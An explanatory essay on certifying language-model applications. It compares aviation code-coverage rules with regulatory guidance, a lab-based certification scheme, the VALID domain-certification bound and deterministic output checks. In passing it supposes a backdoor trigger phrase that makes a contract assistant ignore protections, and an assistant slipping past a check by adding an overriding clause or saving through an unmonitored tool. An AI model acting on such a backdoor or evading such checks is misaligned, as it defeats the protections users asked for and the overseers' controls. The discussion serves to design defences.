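
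In a 1999 survey cited by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, more than 75% of respondents in the aviation software industry called the MC/DC requirement difficult to meet, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many developers also doubted that it found many errors. A single case study by Dupuy and Leveson gives some support for the requirement. The extra tests needed for MC/DC found important errors that functional tests based on the requirements had missed, and they cost not much more than reaching a lower level of coverage.

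### Where the process breaks for a learned model

The first difficulty is linking requirements to parts of the system. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of aviation authorities that a learning system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. A reviewer can point to the condition in the editing function that implements "unless it is locked", but no known group of weights in a language model implements "leave clause 4 alone", so a reviewer cannot trace each weight to a requirement.

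The second is that a gap in coverage no longer means much. Suppose somebody has trained the contract assistant to ignore all protections whenever a message contains a certain phrase, the same kind of back door as user 999. An ordinary prompt already runs all the code, so a coverage report shows no unexecuted condition for anyone to explain. Neuron coverage doesn't solve this, because harmless misspellings raise it about as much as errors do. Code coverage contributes most to an aviation certificate by exposing functions that nobody asked for, and it largely can't do that for a language model.

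The third difficulty is that model versions change. An aircraft maker freezes its software and examines each change before installing it, but a company that builds an assistant on a hosted model may not control when the supplier changes the model. EASA lists sensitivity to model updates among the features that distinguish AI from conventional software. This difficulty is the easiest of the three to solve, and the only one a better contract can solve, because a customer can insist on a fixed version.

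### What the current rules require

Aviation bodies have known about the mismatch for some time. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, set out what a new standard would need before machine learning could go into safety-critical aircraft and ground systems. SAE is writing that standard with its European counterpart EUROCAE, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. A draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The target publication date was June 2026 in slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), but the end of 2026 on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

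EASA also published guidance in March 2024 for systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026 it proposed a further issue of the guidance, which it describes as adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. EASA formally proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

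EASA's summary of this work suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether their data represents the conditions of use. These questions are about coverage of the input domain, and the applicant has to argue for the answers. The summary mentions large language models only as an emerging technology for discussion at an event in September 2026.

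ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 document on safety and AI in road vehicles, calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 guide to testing AI systems, describes neuron coverage and several related measures. It is a technical report, so its guidance is not binding. The newer ISO/IEC 42119 series adapts the general testing standards to AI.

The EU AI Act has the widest reach. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they choose in advance to suit the system's intended purpose. Certificates under the Act last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for other high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to evaluate them and document adversarial testing. The Act entered into force in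 August 2024, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 report on the amending law, the Digital Omnibus.

None of the rules and standards now in force sets a coverage percentage that a language model must reach. That seems right to me as a matter of evidence, given how poorly the available percentages predict failures. (It also means that a supplier who advertises "95% coverage" has chosen both the number and the list behind it.)

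### A certification scheme for language-model applications

In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues propose a scheme that doesn't depend on code coverage. A certification authority chooses a property, such as robustness, and specifies which behaviours count as evidence for it. An accredited laboratory then runs the checks, which can examine the original training, the adaptation to a task, the model's responses, and what the application produces from them.

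The result of one check can determine the next. In one example, an application writes deployment files, which tell servers how to run a program. The laboratory asks for a file that keeps the program available if a server fails. If the file requests several copies of the program, the laboratory next checks whether it routes traffic between them. If the file uses an automatic load balancer, the laboratory instead checks the minimum and maximum number of copies. Choosing checks this way suits language models, which can meet a request in several acceptable ways.

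The authority awards a certificate if at least one complete path through the checks succeeds. The certificate contains the full plan of checks and the evidence collected, so a buyer can see what the laboratory did. In the worked example, one check returns an error and another never runs, but the application still gets its certificate by a different path. The formal definition of a certificate doesn't include an expiry date, and Bena and colleagues leave the rules for a certificate's life cycle to future work.

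They tried the scheme on three parts of a tool that assesses the security of cloud systems. The first part recommends which security checks to run. The laboratory asked a model to pick m checks from a list of n, shuffled the list, and asked again. The measure was

order bias = 1 − (checks chosen both times ÷ m)

so 0 means that the order made no difference. The averages were 0.52 for Gemma 3, 0.64 for Mistral Large, 0.66 for Llama 3.3 and 0.76 for DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, a program that picked checks blindly would have an expected bias of 1 − m/n, which averages 0.79 over the same combinations of m and n. DeepSeek-R1's choices were therefore hardly more consistent than blind ones. Bena and colleagues let the authority set a maximum bias, or none. With no maximum, the Mistral version gets a certificate that records a bias of 0.64, and a buyer has to read past the word "certified" to find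 it.

The second part explains technical results to non-experts. The model had five attempts at each explanation and needed only one to be readable. It still failed because its vocabulary was too difficult at every level of detail in the prompt.

The third part writes deployment files and was given ten attempts per prompt. It passed if at least one file included three required security settings. For one prompt, Code Llama passed with only one such file out of ten. A system with a 10% chance of writing a secure file passes this kind of test 65% of the time, but a customer who generates one file has a 90% chance of getting an insecure one. The rule makes sense if the finished application also generates ten files and reliably selects a secure one. The selector then needs testing too, and the certificate should list it as part of the version.

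The scheme measures whether an application can show certain behaviours under listed checks. It does not measure how often the application behaves that way in use, unless the authority writes a check for that. The authority must also list the acceptable behaviours by hand, so any omissions carry over to the certificate. If a supplier keeps its training secret, the laboratory skips the training stage or relies on the documents available.

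### A guarantee for every prompt

All the evidence so far comes from prompts that somebody tried. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, including attacks not yet invented. It applies to systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that should answer only medical questions.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is the capable general model. G is a small guide model, trained only on text from the intended domain, so it gives very low probabilities to text about anything else. For a prompt x, the system works as follows:

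1. L writes an answer y, which has a length of N tokens.
2. The system calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives to y after reading the prompt, and G(y), the probability that G gives to y without seeing the prompt.
3. It returns the answer if log₂(L(y|x) ÷ G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a limit that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again, up to T times in all. If every attempt fails, it declines to answer.

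The bound follows in a few lines. Take any answer y and any prompt x. In one round, L writes y with probability L(y|x). If L(y|x) is greater than 2^(kN) × G(y), the system discards y, so the chance of returning it is zero. If not, the chance of returning it in that round is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T rounds, so the probability M(y|x) that the whole system returns y satisfies

M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

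The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. G never sees it, so an attacker can't use it to raise the limit.

Suppose that k is 3, T is 1, and G gives each token of a 20-token forbidden answer a probability of 1/256. Then G(y) is 2^-160, and the system returns that answer with a probability of at most 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. If an attacker found a prompt that made L write each token with probability 1/2, the ratio would be far over the limit and the system would discard the answer. The system can return the answer only for prompts that make L very unlikely to write it. For a medical answer of the same length, G might give each token a probability of 1/4. The formula's limit on the probability would then be above 1, so it would not restrict the answer.

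### What the guarantee costs and what it leaves out

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, L was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and G had 184 million. They measured usefulness on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They counted a question as correct only if L chose the right short answer and the filter accepted the full reference answer.

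| Limit on the probability of each listed off-topic answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

The first limit removes about one correct answer in 11, and the second removes more than a third. A company might accept the first loss for a public chatbot, but the second would leave many users without an answer to a reasonable question.

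The limit applies to each off-topic answer separately. A customer would care more about the chance of getting any off-topic answer at all, which could be as large as the sum of the separate limits. Emde and colleagues call that sum intractable. Small variations in wording are enough to push it above 1, which makes it useless as a limit on a probability. A forbidden text with 17 places where either of two words would do has 131,072 versions. If the limit on each version is 1 in 100,000, the sum exceeds 1. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, 34 such places are enough. The true total may be much smaller, but the certificate doesn't establish that.

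The same problem affects their example of a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. They suggest a limit of about one in a billion for each forbidden answer. The company handles about 315 million requests a year, so any particular forbidden answer would appear less than once a year on average. But for a list of 1,000 forbidden answers, the separate limits would allow a total of up to 315 a year.

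In practice, nobody can list all the forbidden answers, so Emde and colleagues calculate the limits for a finite collection, such as answers to general-knowledge questions. Their method covers every prompt but only a sample of the outputs. The possible outputs are also unbounded, but sampling them instead of prompts is still progress, because an attacker controls the prompt and cannot change the limit on a given output.

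The guarantee also covers only whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is true. G has limited understanding and may give similar probabilities to "take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets". It also assigns these probabilities without the question as input. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that could answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. Almost every serious failure of the contract assistant is on topic, such as an edit that changes a payment from 10,000 to 100,000 euros.

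### Checks on outputs and actions

Ordinary code can give a stronger guarantee for some of those failures. Suppose a program compares the contract before and after each edit and rejects the edit if a protected clause has changed by even one character. If the program is correct and every edit has to go through it, no prompt can make the assistant change a protected clause. Because the program has readable conditions and no learned weights, the developer can test it like aviation software, deriving tests from requirements and measuring their coverage with MC/DC.

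EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools. A tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification. This moves the effort from the part that is hard to certify to one that is easier.

The three kinds of evidence compare as follows:

| | Random testing | Domain certification | Deterministic check |
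|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those from the tested distribution | All | All |
| Property | Anything an oracle can judge | Low probability of each particular answer | Anything code can decide |
| Result | Upper limit on the failure rate, with stated confidence | Certain upper limit for each answer | No violations, if the code is right and nothing bypasses it |
| Main cost | Tests and judging | Good answers rejected | Legitimate actions blocked |

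"Anything code can decide" excludes a lot. A program can confirm that clause 4 is unchanged, but the assistant could add a clause 19 stating that clause 4 no longer applies. The assistant might also save an altered copy through a tool that the check doesn't monitor. Catching the first problem requires a reader who understands contracts, or tests with an oracle that can interpret them. The second is an ordinary software design problem, and code coverage can help by showing whether the tests have exercised every way the assistant can save a document.

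### Should certifiers require coverage figures?

The best reason to require coverage criteria is that an outsider can check whether they were met. If a company claims to have tested all 400 ordered pairs of edits, an auditor can ask for the session that covers pair 137, whereas nobody can disprove a claim to have tested "thoroughly". Buyers can also compare two suppliers that use the same published list. Looking for missing items also uncovers gaps in testing, as when Alibaba Cloud's reviewers found untested obligations in agent instructions that had already passed.

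The argument against requiring a coverage number is that the number becomes a goal in itself. Hayhurst and Veerhusen point out that MC/DC applies to every logical expression, including those in assignments, and that developers often misunderstand this. A developer could move a long condition out of an "if" statement into a variable, and a tool that looked only at "if" statements would then report higher coverage for the same tests. If coverage is measured over requirements, a team can raise it by deleting an awkward requirement from the list. If it is measured over prompts, a team can generate thousands of near-identical conversations that fill cells without adding much evidence.

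A high coverage figure may also reassure people who don't know which items it counts. This is a bigger worry for language models than for aircraft. An aviation inspector who sees 100% MC/DC also knows that the tests came from requirements, that engineers traced the code to those requirements, and that someone explained each gap. Without that process, the same percentage would be much weaker evidence.

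One reply is to put coverage inside a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. OpenAI put forward its own proposal on safety cases in September 2026. For the contract assistant, the main claim might be that users seldom lose the protection they asked for. The argument could have these parts:

- **The assistant can't alter the text of a protected clause.** The evidence is the deterministic check, its tests and a review of every route to the document.
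- **It rarely weakens a protected clause by other means, such as a new clause 19.** The evidence is a random sample of sessions, with lawyers as the oracle.
- **The tests included the situations in which protection is likely to fail.** Here the evidence is coverage of standing instructions, summaries and complaints, plus a check of the list against fresh requests.
- **The company will notice if use changes.** This depends on monitoring and on a named person who must act on it.

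In this argument, coverage supports the third claim and helps with the first. If coverage is 90%, a reviewer can ask which situations make up the missing 10% and whether any of them matters to the main claim, questions that an overall threshold would not prompt.

The people who write safety cases usually want the system approved. They can collect evidence for each claim they include and leave out any they can't support, so an independent reviewer has to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence, much as a tester looks for missing requirements. Certifiers could get most of the benefit of coverage by requiring the list, the gaps and an explanation of each gap. A single pass mark adds little and encourages the gaming described above.

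### What to retest after an update

In ordinary software, coverage records help a team decide which tests to run first after a change. If a programmer alters one function, the team can start with the tests that run it. Coverage records can't narrow the choice this way after a model is retrained, because retraining can alter any weight and every weight may affect any answer. A fix for currency conversion could change how the assistant treats standing instructions.

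What the team must repeat depends on which part changed:

| Change | Repeat | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, system prompt or sampling settings | All tests of the assistant's behaviour, including long sessions | Tests of the deterministic check |
| Summariser, or the rule that triggers it | Sessions long enough to trigger a summary | Sessions too short to trigger one |
| Deterministic check | Its requirements-based tests and code coverage | Tests of the edits that the model proposes |
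| Guide model in VALID | All the limits, and the share of good answers rejected | Tests of the unfiltered model |
| Users or purpose | The failure rate, and the check of the list against fresh requests | Results for kinds of request that have not changed |

When the model changes, a team can usually reuse the list of items to cover and the test inputs, but not the old results. The team should compare the two versions test by test, because totals can hide new faults. Suppose the old version passed 990 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 992. The new version may have fixed eight failures and introduced six. If those six all involve protected clauses, the new version is worse on the property the certificate covers, even though its score is higher.

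The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning after release, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A certificate that could last four years may therefore end with the next major update. A company that updates its model every month has a strong reason to make the certified property depend on parts of the system that change less often.

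VALID's bound depends on G, k and T, but not on L. A company can therefore replace L with a newer model and keep every limit it has calculated, as long as the filter uses the probabilities with which the new model actually writes its answers. It would still have to measure how many good answers the filter now rejects. The deterministic check also works with the new model, since it rejects a change to clause 4 whichever model proposed it.
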